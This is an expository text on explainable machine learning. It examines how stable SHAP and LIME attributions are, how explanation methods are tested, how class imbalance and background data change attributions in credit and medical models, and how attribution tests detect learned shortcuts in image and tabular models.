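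The rankings barely changed in any version, with a median rank correlation with the original of at least 0.979 and typically the same top three features. The predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of people. However, 45% to 94% of people had an unusually large change in their SHAP score for age while their predicted class stayed the same. A lender that checked only decisions or rankings would miss these changes, which would matter to anyone who quoted the scores.

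The scores changed because the model's effective input changed, not because KernelSHAP malfunctioned. Patel proves that rounding ages before they reach the model has exactly the same effect as explaining the original model with both the person's age and the ages in the background data rounded. Patel also cites Hwang and colleagues, who warn that someone could exploit such encoding choices to make a discriminatory model appear neutral.

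### Comparing methods

The analyst can now apply a different method to the same model and compare the explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners what they regarded as disagreement between two explanations. The answers included different top features and different orders, and the researchers turned them into six measures. Rank agreement requires a shared top feature to have the same position in both explanations, sign agreement requires it to push the prediction in the same direction, and signed rank agreement requires both. If SHAP gives the applicant's debt +0.06 and LIME gives it −0.01, both may list debt in the top three, but the two disagree on its sign.

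The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. It argues that such disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share the same baseline and other assumptions, and that otherwise it reflects those choices. This is slightly too strict, because Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline must agree if a model simply adds up a separate curve for each feature. If they disagree and both calculations are accurate, the model contains interactions.

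When SHAP and LIME give debt opposite signs, the analyst can lower the debt and rerun the model to see how the prediction changes. Averaging the two scores would have no clear meaning. Even when the methods agree, both may be wrong in the same way, because both can query the model on combinations of feature values that no real person could have.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanations a training goal. A model trained this way might be easier to explain, but the agreement would no longer be independent evidence that the explanations were right.

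Explanations can also differ between models when the attribution method is the same. In the freight study, the six models' average accuracies ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%. Their SHAP rankings had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98, but these were high mainly because most of the 47 features mattered little to any of the models. The average Jaccard similarity of their top five features was only 0.44. Logistic regression and the smaller neural networks relied heavily on the destination country, while the tree ensembles and the largest network relied more on quantity, price and weight. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that also agree on their predictions, and attributes the remaining differences in SHAP values to the type of model.

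### Deleting features

If an attribution is faithful, removing the features it ranks highest should change the output more than removing other features. A deletion test replaces the top-ranked features with neutral values and measures how much the prediction changes. An insertion test starts with a neutral input and restores the features in order of importance. If the ranking is good, the prediction should rise quickly.

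Balfaqih and Arief replaced the top five SHAP features of each freight model with their averages. This shifted the predicted probability of air transport by 18.3 percentage points on average and changed 22.5% of the predicted classes. Replacing five random features shifted the probability by 4.7 points and changed 5.2% of the classes. Replacing LIME's top five features shifted the probability by 16.3 points.

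However, random features are easy to outperform in this dataset. Only four of the 47 features are numerical, and the rest are yes-or-no columns, mostly for individual countries. About 63% of random sets of five contain none of the numerical features. The gap between SHAP and LIME is much smaller, which shows that the result depends on the comparison chosen. Permutation importance would be another demanding comparison. The test also can't establish that the top five features are in the right order, because it removes them together.

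Deletion can create inputs unlike anything in the training data. The Nigeria column averages about 0.13, but a real shipment either goes to Nigeria or doesn't. The prediction may then move because the input is strange rather than because the feature is important. To reduce this problem, Balfaqih and Arief repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data. Replacing SHAP's top five features still moved the probability more than replacing random features did, by 19.3 points compared with 5.9. But they drew each column's value separately, so a test shipment could still have two destinations or none.

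Another remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), deletes the top-ranked features from all the data and trains a new model, so that the model is tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. The ranking passes if accuracy falls much further than it does when random features are deleted. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* considers this one of the more defensible tests, although it requires training a new model for each number of features deleted.

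ROAR can fail a correct explanation, because the retrained model can replace lost information with correlated features. Suppose the lender's model relies entirely on missed payments, and a credit-bureau score contains almost the same information. An explanation that ranks missed payments first is correct, but a model retrained without them can use the bureau score instead and lose hardly any accuracy, so the explanation fails the test. ROAR is therefore better for finding information that the rest of the data can't replace than for checking what an existing model uses.

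### Randomising the model

Randomisation tests destroy what a model has learned and check whether the explanation changes. For a neural network, the analyst replaces the trained weights with random numbers, often one layer at a time. If the heat map for a photograph of a bird still outlines the bird once all the weights are random, the outline must come from the photograph or the explanation method, since nothing the network learned in training remains.

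Guided backpropagation failed the best-known tests, which were run by Adebayo and colleagues. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients passed, and the evidence for variants of Grad-CAM is mixed, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. These results apply to particular networks and software, so a method that passed may not pass on a new system.

SHAP and LIME calculate their scores from the model's outputs, so their scores will almost always change when those outputs become random. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence that they are faithful. For a tree ensemble, the lender could shuffle the default labels among applicants and retrain the model, so that any link between the features and default would be accidental. If the day of the week on which people applied ranked first in both the original and retrained models, its rank probably had little to do with default.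 Failing either kind of test is more informative than passing, because an explanation can change with the model and still describe it badly.

### Data with known answers

Real data rarely come with a correct attribution, but an analyst can create artificial data from a known formula. Five of the 17 toolkits that Le and colleagues reviewed included datasets with reference explanations. One of them, OpenXAI, supplies 5,000 artificial cases with 20 numerical features. A human annotation, such as a doctor's outline of a tumour, may not match the correct attribution, because the model may have used something else in the image.

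Knowing the formula that generated the data is also not enough to test an explainer if the model learned something different. A low score could then come from an error in the model or in the explainer. The analyst can avoid this ambiguity by running the explainer on the formula itself instead of on a trained model.

Suppressor variables, like the Christmas spending in the previous section, show that a "correct answer" depends on the question. Let *z* and *d* be independent random numbers with means of 0 and variances of 1. The outcome is *z*, and the two features are:

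*x*₁ = *z* + *d*, and *x*₂ = *d*

The model *x*₁ − *x*₂ predicts the outcome perfectly, although *x*₂ is not associated with it. The SHAP value of *x*₂ is −*x*₂, which is rarely zero. A nonzero value is wrong if the explanation should pick out features associated with the outcome, but right if it should pick out features that the model uses.

A deletion test can't resolve this. Setting *x*₂ to its average changes the prediction to *z* + *d*, and the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains falls from 100% to 0%. Retraining on *x*₁ alone gives *x*₁/2 as the best prediction, which explains 50%. Both results make *x*₂ look important. Someone choosing a benchmark should therefore check which definition it uses, because a method that passes under one can fail under the other.

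### The same test in different toolkits

Software can also disagree about how well an explanation performs. Le and colleagues examined infidelity, a measure that compares the change in output predicted by the attributions φ with the actual change when the analyst subtracts a random disturbance *I* from the input:

infidelity = average of ( Σ *I*ⱼφⱼ − ( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*) ) )²

One handwritten digit was explained with three methods, and the results were scored with the measure's original code and three toolkits, using the default settings. Quantus is a toolkit for evaluating explanations, and InterpretDL is a general explanation toolkit. GradientShap uses gradients to approximate SHAP values.

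| Software | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

Lower values are better, and all four programs rank the methods in the same order. The values differ enormously, which Le and colleagues attribute to different default disturbances. For example, if a model's true slope is 2 and the attribution is 2.1, a disturbance of 1 gives an infidelity of 0.01, while a disturbance of 100 gives 100. The gaps between methods also differ. In Captum, the plain gradient is only slightly worse than GradientShap, while in Quantus it is about 200 times worse.

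One image is too little evidence that the order holds in general. Le and colleagues recommend comparing scores only within one toolkit and reporting its version and settings.

In later work, Balfaqih and Arief checked explanation software more directly. They wrote their own KernelSHAP program and tested it on logistic regression, where a feature's exact SHAP value in log-odds is β(*x* − mean). The errors were below 0.000005. The lender could test its software in the same way, by fitting a logistic regression and comparing each score with the formula. It would need to calculate the mean from the same background applicants that the software uses.

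## How class imbalance changes explanations

A shortage of defaulters can change the lender's explanations in three ways. A model trained on few defaulters varies more between retrainings, and so do its attributions. The share of defaulters in the background data also shifts the reference point that SHAP compares each applicant with. Finally, some scales and performance scores give the rare class so little weight that its patterns disappear from the results. Rebalancing the training data is the usual response, but it doesn't solve all of these problems and can make some worse.

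### Scarce cases and unstable models

Logistic regression gives a rough idea of how much scarcity matters. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a modest effect, the standard error of its coefficient is about:

standard error ≈ 1 / √( *N* *p* (1 − *p*) )

*N* is the number of training rows and *p* is the share of defaulters. The standard error measures how much the coefficient would typically vary between fresh samples of applicants. A SHAP value in such a model is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, so uncertainty in the coefficient makes the SHAP value uncertain too.

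| Training data | Defaulters | Repayers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's records | 600 | 9,400 | 0.042 |
| Same defaulters, most repayers dropped | 600 | 600 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 records with 1% defaults | 100 | 9,900 | 0.101 |
| 10,000 records with 50% defaults | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.020 |

A lender that drops 8,800 repayers to balance its data therefore only loses information, which makes its estimate of the coefficient about 37% less certain. Data on more defaulters would make the estimate more certain.

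Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, trained random forests and XGBoost models on UK residential mortgage data from 2016 to 2020, making defaults progressively rarer. SHAP and LIME explanations of the models became less stable with each increase in imbalance, and results were similar on two public credit datasets.

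Ballegeer and colleagues extended the test to logistic regression and neural networks on four credit datasets. They resampled the training data to eight default rates between 1% and 30%, retrained each model 25 times at each rate, and explained the same 300 test applicants every time. The coefficient of variation of the scores rose as defaults became rarer, most sharply at 1% and 3%. But on two of the datasets, disagreement between SHAP's rankings did not rise steadily with imbalance.

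Ballegeer and colleagues also tested cost-sensitive models, which penalise training errors according to the money at stake in each loan. At every default rate, the SHAP scores of these models varied more than those of ordinary models. They suggest that the costs obscure the link between features and default. A few very large loans may also dominate the training, so that even fewer defaulters would have much influence on the model.

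The design makes it hard to say how much of the instability comes from imbalance itself. All the training sets for a given dataset had the same number of rows, so a lower default rate also meant fewer defaulters. The smallest dataset has about 700 applicants for training out of 1,000, including 210 defaulters at a 30% default rate but only 7 at 1%. The 30% training sets also used all 700 available rows, so unless the researchers sampled with replacement, all 25 models were trained on the same applicants. That alone would make the explanations look more stable at 30%. The SHAP explainer also used the resampled training data as its background, so the reference group changed with every retraining.

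Scarcity doesn't explain one result. In the largest dataset, whose real default rate is 6.74%, SHAP and LIME scores also became less stable when Ballegeer and colleagues rebalanced the training data so that defaulters made up 25% or more. The formula above predicts the opposite, because these training sets had the most defaulters and the same total number of rows. The researchers tuned the models' settings separately at each default rate, so the models at 25% may have been more complex, but the experiment can't confirm this. Moving towards balance therefore won't necessarily make a lender's explanations more stable.

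The most striking figures come from artificial data. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads generated ten features in two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group. They trained 30 models at each class ratio and counted how many of the 20 pairs of correlated features changed order too often between models.

| Ratio of positive to negative cases | Unstable pairs | Highest flip rate |
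|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 7 of 20 | 0.480 |
| 1:3 | 19 of 20 | 0.517 |
| 1:5, 1:10 and 1:20 | 20 of 20 | 0.517 |

The flip rate for two features is the share of model pairs that rank them in opposite orders. With 30 models, its maximum is 0.517, which occurs when 15 models rank one feature higher and 15 rank the other higher. The least stable pair of features was already close to that limit in balanced data, with a split of 19 to 11. Imbalance mainly made other pairs of features less stable.

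Caraker and colleagues explain that a small class constrains the model less, so training can produce more models that fit about equally well but use different features. Deleting data had a similar effect. With a correlation of 0.9, removing 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20. This suggests that the instability comes from a loss of information, which class imbalance and missing values can both cause.

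The researchers conclude that instability is "essentially universal" in healthcare and fraud detection, but one artificial dataset can't establish that. The count covers only strongly correlated features, and the test for instability is easy to fail. If 2 of the 30 models disagree with the other 28, the flip rate is already 13%, above the 10% limit that the researchers use elsewhere. The count also can't rise above 20, so the sweep doesn't show whether a ratio of 1:20 is worse than 1:5.

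### The class mix of the background data

The class mix of the background data can be enough to reverse the sign of a SHAP value. Suppose the lender's model calculates an applicant's log-odds of default as 2*x* plus a constant, where *x* is a measure of recent payment problems. It averages 1 among defaulters and 0 among repayers. If a share *q* of the background applicants are defaulters, the background mean of *x* is also *q*, and the SHAP value is:

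score = 2(*x* − *q*)

For an applicant with *x* = 0.4, the score depends on the background as follows:

| Background data | Share of defaulters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers only | 0% | +0.80 |
| All applicants | 6% | +0.68 |
| Table rebalanced with the XAI toolbox's defaults | 40% | 0.00 |
| Equal numbers of each class | 50% | −0.20 |
| Defaulters only | 100% | −1.20 |

All five scores are correct. The applicant has more payment problems than the average applicant, so the score is positive with a 6% background. But the applicant's 0.4 is below 0.5, the midpoint between the average defaulter and the average repayer, so the score is negative with a balanced background. A lender can switch reference groups by accident if it rebalances its data for training and then passes the same table to SHAP as the background. Payment problems may then appear irrelevant or even favourable.

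For marginal SHAP values, the analyst can get the score for any class mix from two calculations, one with only defaulters as background and one with only repayers:

score(*q*) = *q* × score(defaulters) + (1 − *q*) × score(repayers)

In the example, 0.06 × (−1.20) + 0.94 × 0.80 gives the +0.68 in the table. The formula works for any model, because the marginal value function is an average over the background rows. It fails if the software averages probabilities and then converts the average to log-odds, as KernelSHAP's logit option does.

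Global rankings can change too. Suppose 60% of defaulters and 5% of repayers have recently missed a payment, and that a missed payment adds 2 to the log-odds. Over all 10,000 applicants, the mean absolute SHAP value for missed payments is 0.30 with a background containing 6% defaulters and 0.71 with a balanced one. In the same additive model, a feature with the same average in both classes would keep its importance. If its importance were 0.50, that feature would rank above missed payments with the 6% background and below them with the balanced one.

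Scores also depend on which applicants are randomly sampled for the background. A background of 100 applicants contains 6 defaulters on average, but the number usually ranges from 2 to 11. If *x* has its usual average within each class, the score for the applicant with *x* = 0.4 would be +0.76 with 2 defaulters and +0.58 with 11. The sample may contain no cases at all from a rarer class. The chance of this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for a class that makes up 1% of the data, and about 13% for group B's defaulters, who make up 2% of the lender's records.

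In the linear example, leaving out a 1% class would change the score only from +0.78 to +0.80. The omission can matter much more on the probability scale. If a model predicts a risk of 0.80 for the rare class and 0.002 for everyone else, the base value should be about 0.010, but without the rare class it is 0.002. The analyst can prevent this by sampling rows from each class in proportion to its real share, with the number per class fixed in advance.

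### Balanced or deployment-like background data

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, argue that the background data for SHAP should contain equal numbers from each class. They trained a neural network on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to predict which patients would die there, using 21 measurements such as age and blood chemistry. About 8.8% of the patients died. They then calculated SHAP values using backgrounds with either 8.8% or 50% deaths.

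The researchers first looked for patients whose scores didn't fit the general trend, such as an older patient whose age appeared to lower the predicted risk. They marked 14 such points on the chart made with the 8.8% background. Changing to a balanced background removed 11 of them. They then balanced the explanation data, the set of patients whose predictions they explained, by keeping every patient who died and a sample of those who survived. This removed two more.

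This is weak evidence that the balanced scores were better. The researchers chose the points because they looked odd in one chart, so many would probably look less odd in any other. A fair comparison would also count new odd points in the second chart. An unusual score may also correctly describe an interaction between features. The last two points disappeared, which is especially hard to count as a correction. With a fixed model and background, a patient's SHAP values don't depend on which other patients the analyst explains, so the sampling may have dropped those two patients from the chart.

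The researchers also ranked the measurements by mean absolute SHAP value and trained new networks on only the top few. With the top three, the AUC was 0.733 for the original ranking and 0.747 for the ranking from balanced data. This gain of 0.014 is about as large as the margin of error that Liu and colleagues report for their full model's AUC, so it may not recur with other patients. With the top nine, the AUC was 0.812 for both rankings, and with twelve or more the two AUCs never differed by more than 0.001. Backgrounds with 20% to 40% deaths gave no consistent improvement.

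Balancing the explanation data had a clearer practical benefit, cutting the calculation time from about 17 minutes to under 4. It also gives the rare class more weight in a global chart, which is useful if the chart is meant to describe that class.

The lender should choose its background according to the question it wants to answer. If a refused applicant asks why their predicted risk is higher than average, the background should resemble the people who apply, with about 6% defaulters. A balanced background shows which of the applicant's features push the prediction above or below the model's average prediction for an equal mix of defaulters and repayers. A developer who wants to know how the model separates the classes may find that useful, but the base value would be hard to explain to a customer because no real group of applicants has a 50% default rate.

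Liu and colleagues write that imbalanced background data probably leads SHAP to "overestimate" the scores of the rare class. Those scores are larger because a defaulter differs more from the average applicant than from an equal mix of defaulters and non-defaulters. They would be overestimates only if the equal mix were the right comparison.

### Scores that hide the rare class

Permutation importance can miss the rare class completely if the analyst measures performance by accuracy. Suppose the lender's model never predicts a default risk above 0.5, which is plausible when only 6% of applicants default. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the program classifies everyone as a repayer and has an accuracy of 94%. If the analyst shuffles missed payments and all the predictions stay below 0.5, the accuracy is still 94%:

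importance = 0.94 − 0.94 = 0

The same is true of every other feature, so a chart of these results would suggest that the model uses none of them, even if it ranks applicants well enough to have an AUC of 0.80.

Lowering the threshold can even make a useful feature's importance negative. Suppose the lender flags everyone with a predicted risk above 0.15. The model flags 500 people, of whom 200 default, so it is right about 9,300 of the 10,000 applicants. If shuffling missed payments leaves nobody above the threshold, accuracy rises from 93% to 94%. Missed payments then have an importance of −0.01, although the model catches no defaulters after the shuffle.

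Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, avoids this problem. It falls from about 65% to 50% in the example, giving missed payments an importance of 0.15. AUC and log loss don't need a threshold, so they are usually better choices for a model that outputs probabilities.

Averaging SHAP values over everyone can also hide the rare class. In the earlier example with the 6% background, missed payments have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.30 overall, which is close to the 0.25 among repayers and far below the 1.17 among defaulters. A chart with separate bars for the two classes would show the difference without changing the model or the background.

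*Understanding Imbalanced Data* (Dablain, Bellinger and colleagues, 2024) argues that explaining image predictions one at a time can miss the properties of a whole class. It proposes finding each class's typical examples, subgroups and outliers instead. This could reveal, for instance, that a rare class contains two very different kinds of image, which an average of heat maps would blur together.

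### When a different explanation is correct

Rai and colleagues tested how much explanations change with the class mix of the training data. They used British primary-care records from about 1.4 million patients, of whom 8,412 (0.6%) developed lung cancer. They built training sets of equal size, with cancer shares from 50% down to the original 0.6%, and trained XGBoost, a random forest and a neural network on each. They explained each model's predictions for the same 100 test patients and compared the top ten features with those from the version trained on balanced data.

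Agreement fell as cancer cases became rarer. When the researchers compared the 0.6% and 50% versions, fewer than 10% of the features in the two top-ten lists had the same rank in both. This was true for all three types of model and for both SHAP and LIME. In a separate comparison of 100 patients with cancer and 100 without, agreement fell by similar amounts in both groups.

Rai and colleagues compared explanations of models trained on different training sets and concluded that imbalance makes explanations less reliable. But different models should often have different explanations, so this comparison can't show that SHAP or LIME became less faithful. Showing that would require comparing each explanation with the model it describes, for example with a deletion test.

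In their plots of predicted risk against age, the balanced XGBoost model's predictions rose with age, as doctors would expect, while the curve for the 0.6% version jumped up and down. The erratic curve may accurately describe a model that had learned the effect of age badly.

A shortage of cancer cases probably explains much of that poor learning. If the balanced training set used all 6,730 available cancer cases, it contained 13,460 patients. A set of the same size with 0.6% cancer cases would contain only about 81 cases. A health service that trained on all its records would keep the original class mix but still have 6,730 cases, so the experiment provides little evidence about how such a model would behave.

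Part of the change comes from the scale, because the same step in log-odds moves a very low probability much less than one near 50%. If heavy smoking adds 1 to the log-odds, it raises a probability of 50% by about 23 percentage points, but a probability of 0.6% by only about 1 point.

For one patient with lung cancer, Rai and colleagues report that LIME's coefficient for age fell from 0.15 in the balanced XGBoost model to 0.01 in the 0.6% version, and SHAP's score for smoking fell from 0.16 to 0.05. The change of scale could account for reductions this large even if the models had learned similar effects. The researchers acknowledge that their balanced models overstate the probability of cancer, which is a problem because those models serve as the reference. The correction for downsampling in "Counting imbalance in a dataset before training" would put the predictions on a comparable scale.

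Rank agreement also exaggerates some differences, since it falls to zero if the tenth feature moves to first place and the other nine each drop by one. The researchers compared every model with a single balanced version of its type. Explanations from two balanced models trained on different samples would also differ somewhat, but the researchers didn't measure by how much.

The lender could separate these effects by training several models on each class mix and explaining all of them in log-odds with the same background data. If the explanations differ no more between class mixes than between models trained on the same mix, the class mix has made little difference. The lender can then keep one model and change only the background, which in the earlier example with *x* = 0.4 changes the score from +0.68 to −0.20.

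### What synthetic oversampling does to attributions

Studies of how SMOTE's artificial cases affect attributions seem to disagree, partly because they measure different things.

Liu, whose calibration tests are described in the section on counting imbalance, also compared SHAP rankings for gradient-boosted trees trained with and without SMOTE. On a German credit dataset with 48 features after encoding, the rankings had a correlation of 0.96, and the top features kept their order. Liu concludes that SMOTE distorted the predicted probabilities but changed little of what the model learned. That conclusion rests on one dataset, in which about 30% of applicants are bad risks, so SMOTE added relatively few artificial cases.

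*Hyperparameter Sensitivity of SMOTE and its Effects on Model Explainability* (Holmin, 2026), a master's thesis at Lund University, found larger effects. Holmin trained XGBoost on 11 medical datasets and measured the percentage change in mean absolute SHAP and LIME values compared with a model trained without oversampling. SHAP values changed more when SMOTE added more cases, and both methods' values changed more in highly imbalanced datasets. The number of neighbours, the way SMOTE placed new cases between existing ones, and added random noise made no systematic difference.

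These results are compatible, because scores can change in size without changing order. A small change in log-odds changes the probability *p* by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). Moving from a 30% risk to 50% raises this factor from 0.21 to 0.25, an increase of 19%. Moving from 2% to 50% raises it almost 13-fold. In a very imbalanced dataset, scores on the probability scale can therefore grow many times larger after SMOTE, even if the model relies on the same features in the same order. To test whether SMOTE distorts what a model learns, researchers should compare rankings or log-odds as well as the sizes of the scores.

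SMOTE can also affect how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) added random noise of about 3% to the numerical features of 100 test cases and recalculated their SHAP values 20 times. Its stability score is 1 if the SHAP values stay the same and 0 if the average change is at least as large as the original values. Changes in the top-ranked features count most. The table gives the scores without and with SMOTE.

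| Model | Customer churn (26.5% positive) | German credit (30%) | Staff departures (16.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.954 → 0.955 | 0.973 → 0.959 | 0.936 → 0.772 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 → 0.858 | 0.894 → 0.910 | 0.808 → 0.761 |
| LightGBM | 0.879 → 0.821 | 0.930 → 0.905 | 0.936 → 0.700 |
| CatBoost | 0.903 → 0.870 | 0.969 → 0.956 | 0.961 → 0.867 |

SMOTE made little difference to most models of churn and credit but lowered the stability of all four models of staff departures. The staff dataset is the most imbalanced of the three, but it also has the most features and only about 237 departures among 1,470 employees. Three datasets are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

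A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean a worse model or explanation. Without SMOTE, the random forest for staff departures was poor at identifying people who would leave, with an F1 of only 0.17. SMOTE raised this to 0.33 but made the explanations more sensitive to noise. An employer might reasonably accept less stable explanations to get a model that identifies more of the people who will leave.

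*K-IPO* (2026) proposes a way to control how oversampling affects attributions. The procedure generates artificial cases with SMOTE or another method and accepts a batch only if adding it preserves the original ranking of features by importance. The researchers tested it on 20 imbalanced datasets. With few rare cases, however, the original ranking may itself be partly arbitrary. If income ranks above savings in one training run and below it in the next, the lender would be selecting artificial defaulters to preserve an ordering that arose by chance. It would be safer to retrain the original model several times first and preserve only the parts of the ranking that stay the same.

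## Looking for shortcuts learned from the data

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the collected data but has no connection to the task. Shortcuts usually come from how the data was collected. Suppose a lung hospital supplies 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 800 show pneumonia, and a general clinic supplies another 1,000, of which 50 do. Only the hospital's images have a printed tag. A program that answered "pneumonia" for every tagged image and "no pneumonia" for the rest would be right about 800 of the hospital's images and 950 of the clinic's, an accuracy of 87.5%. Training reinforces whatever reduces errors, and a tag is much easier to learn than a faint shadow on a lung.

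A random test set won't reveal the problem, because its images have the same tags. The program fails only when a third hospital, whose images have no tags, starts using it. It then classifies every patient as healthy. Counting the labels alone wouldn't help, because 850 cases of pneumonia among 2,000 images looks fairly balanced. Counts by source and label, as in "Counting imbalance in a dataset before training", would show the skew, but only if someone had recorded the source.

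### Early successes

LIME's inventors deliberately created the best-known example of a learned shortcut. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the other two misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it.

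The students had an easier task than most auditors because snow is easy to recognise, several of the images contained it, and the two mistakes were a strong hint. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the improvement may have come from simply looking again.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined a real case, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York but only 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the two hospitals' test images only by which hospital they came from gave an AUC of 0.861. Recognising the hospital therefore helps a model to rank a mixed set of images, but not images from a single hospital. A neural network trained on both hospitals' images reached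 an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's.

To test this explanation, they built datasets of 20,000 patients with the same overall pneumonia rate of 5% but different rates at the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana, the third hospital system. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because they come from 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to be due to chance.

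Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But covering the token would not have removed the shortcut, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The maps also came from the hospital network, so they don't show what the pneumonia network used.

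### Testing a suspected shortcut

An attribution can suggest a shortcut, but confirming it takes an experiment on the model. A practical procedure has four steps:

1. Form a hypothesis, for example that the hospital's tag raises the predicted risk of pneumonia.
2. Compute attributions for images that contain the tag, and for the class that it should favour.
3. Add the tag to images without it, or cover it where it is present, and record the change in predictions.
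4. Make a similar change that should not matter, such as covering an equal area in another corner, and compare the results.

Suppose an auditor does this with the invented X-ray model:

| Change | Images | Predictions that change |
|---|---|---|
| Paste the tag onto clinic images classified as healthy | 200 | 130 (65%) |
| Paste an unrelated label of the same size onto them | 200 | 6 (3%) |
| Cover the tag on hospital images classified as pneumonia | 100 | 58 (58%) |
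| Cover an equal area in another corner | 100 | 4 (4%) |

Covering the tag changes far more predictions than the control does, so the model relies on the tag. The auditor should also record the changes in log-odds, because covering a tag can shift many scores without pushing them across the threshold. If covering the tag had changed nothing, the model might still have recognised the hospital from other parts of the image.

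The choice of images in step 2 matters because a heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, even if the model called a clinic patient with pneumonia healthy because the tag was missing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows this with an artificial patch that was in training images but not in a misclassified test image. Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch, but tracing the prediction back to influential training images revealed it.

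DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied much the same procedure to a real problem. They copied the approach used for recently published COVID-19 models, in which the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. The 408 positive images came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease. Heat maps often highlighted the markers labelling left and right, printed arrows and the edges of the image.

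The researchers then swapped markers between positive and negative images. Swapping in the marker style more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping in the other style lowered them. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. On X-rays from new hospitals, the models lost half their predictive performance.

The lender can screen tabular data for shortcuts without altering any records. Suppose its collections staff re-enter the file of everyone they contact, using a form that leaves the phone type blank. The field is then blank for 480 of the 600 defaulters but only 100 of the 9,400 repayers. It will never be blank for a new applicant, so the pattern can't help predict new defaults. If the model flags 60 of the 100 repayers with a blank field (60%) but only 465 of the other 9,300 (5%), it may be using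 the blank.

*UNMASK* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for text classifiers. It tests whether the model predicts the label associated with a cue unusually often on texts that contain the cue but have a different true label. It alters texts, a more demanding step, only for cues that pass this test. The lender also needs to alter its records, because staff may have contacted those 100 repayers for paying late, which would make them look risky anyway. Filling in the phone type and rerunning the model would show whether the model is relying on the phone field or on other signs of risk.

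### When nobody knows what to look for

In the cases above, the researchers either planted the shortcut or had good reason to suspect it. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help someone who didn't know what to look for. They trained neural networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. For each task, they marked the training images of one class with a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They counted the blur as non-visible because people rarely notice it.

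To confirm that a model relied on a mark, the researchers added the mark to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes. The model's score was the share of these images that then moved into the favoured class. A model that scored above 0.85 counted as a shortcut model, while a normal model had to score below 0.1 for every mark and class. The invented X-ray model above, with a score of 0.65, would have fallen between the two limits.

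They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared heat maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for bone age, with ranges covering the first three methods and figures for guided backpropagation in brackets.

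| Measure | Heat maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Shortcut model on a marked image, with the mark's true position | 0.65–0.67 (0.81) | 0.19–0.21 (0.13) |
| Unknown signal | Shortcut and normal models, both on an unmarked image | 0.35–0.39 (0.75) | 0.24–0.29 (0.64) |
| False alarm | Normal and shortcut models, both on a marked image | 0.51–0.55 (0.68) | 0.47–0.49 (0.51) |
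| False alarm against the true position | Normal model on a marked image, with the mark's true position | 0.46–0.56 (0.61) | Not reported |

A high value is good in the first row and bad in the others. The maps pointed to the tag fairly well when the analyst knew about it and explained images that contained it. They did not reveal the blur, even when the analyst knew about it.

The maps often gave false alarms, highlighting the tag even when the model did not use it. For dog breeds, normal models' maps scored 0.73 to 0.81 for matching the tag's position, while shortcut models' maps scored 0.71 to 0.88. An analyst could hardly have told from a highlighted tag which kind of model had produced the map, which is a strong reason not to skip the third step of the procedure.

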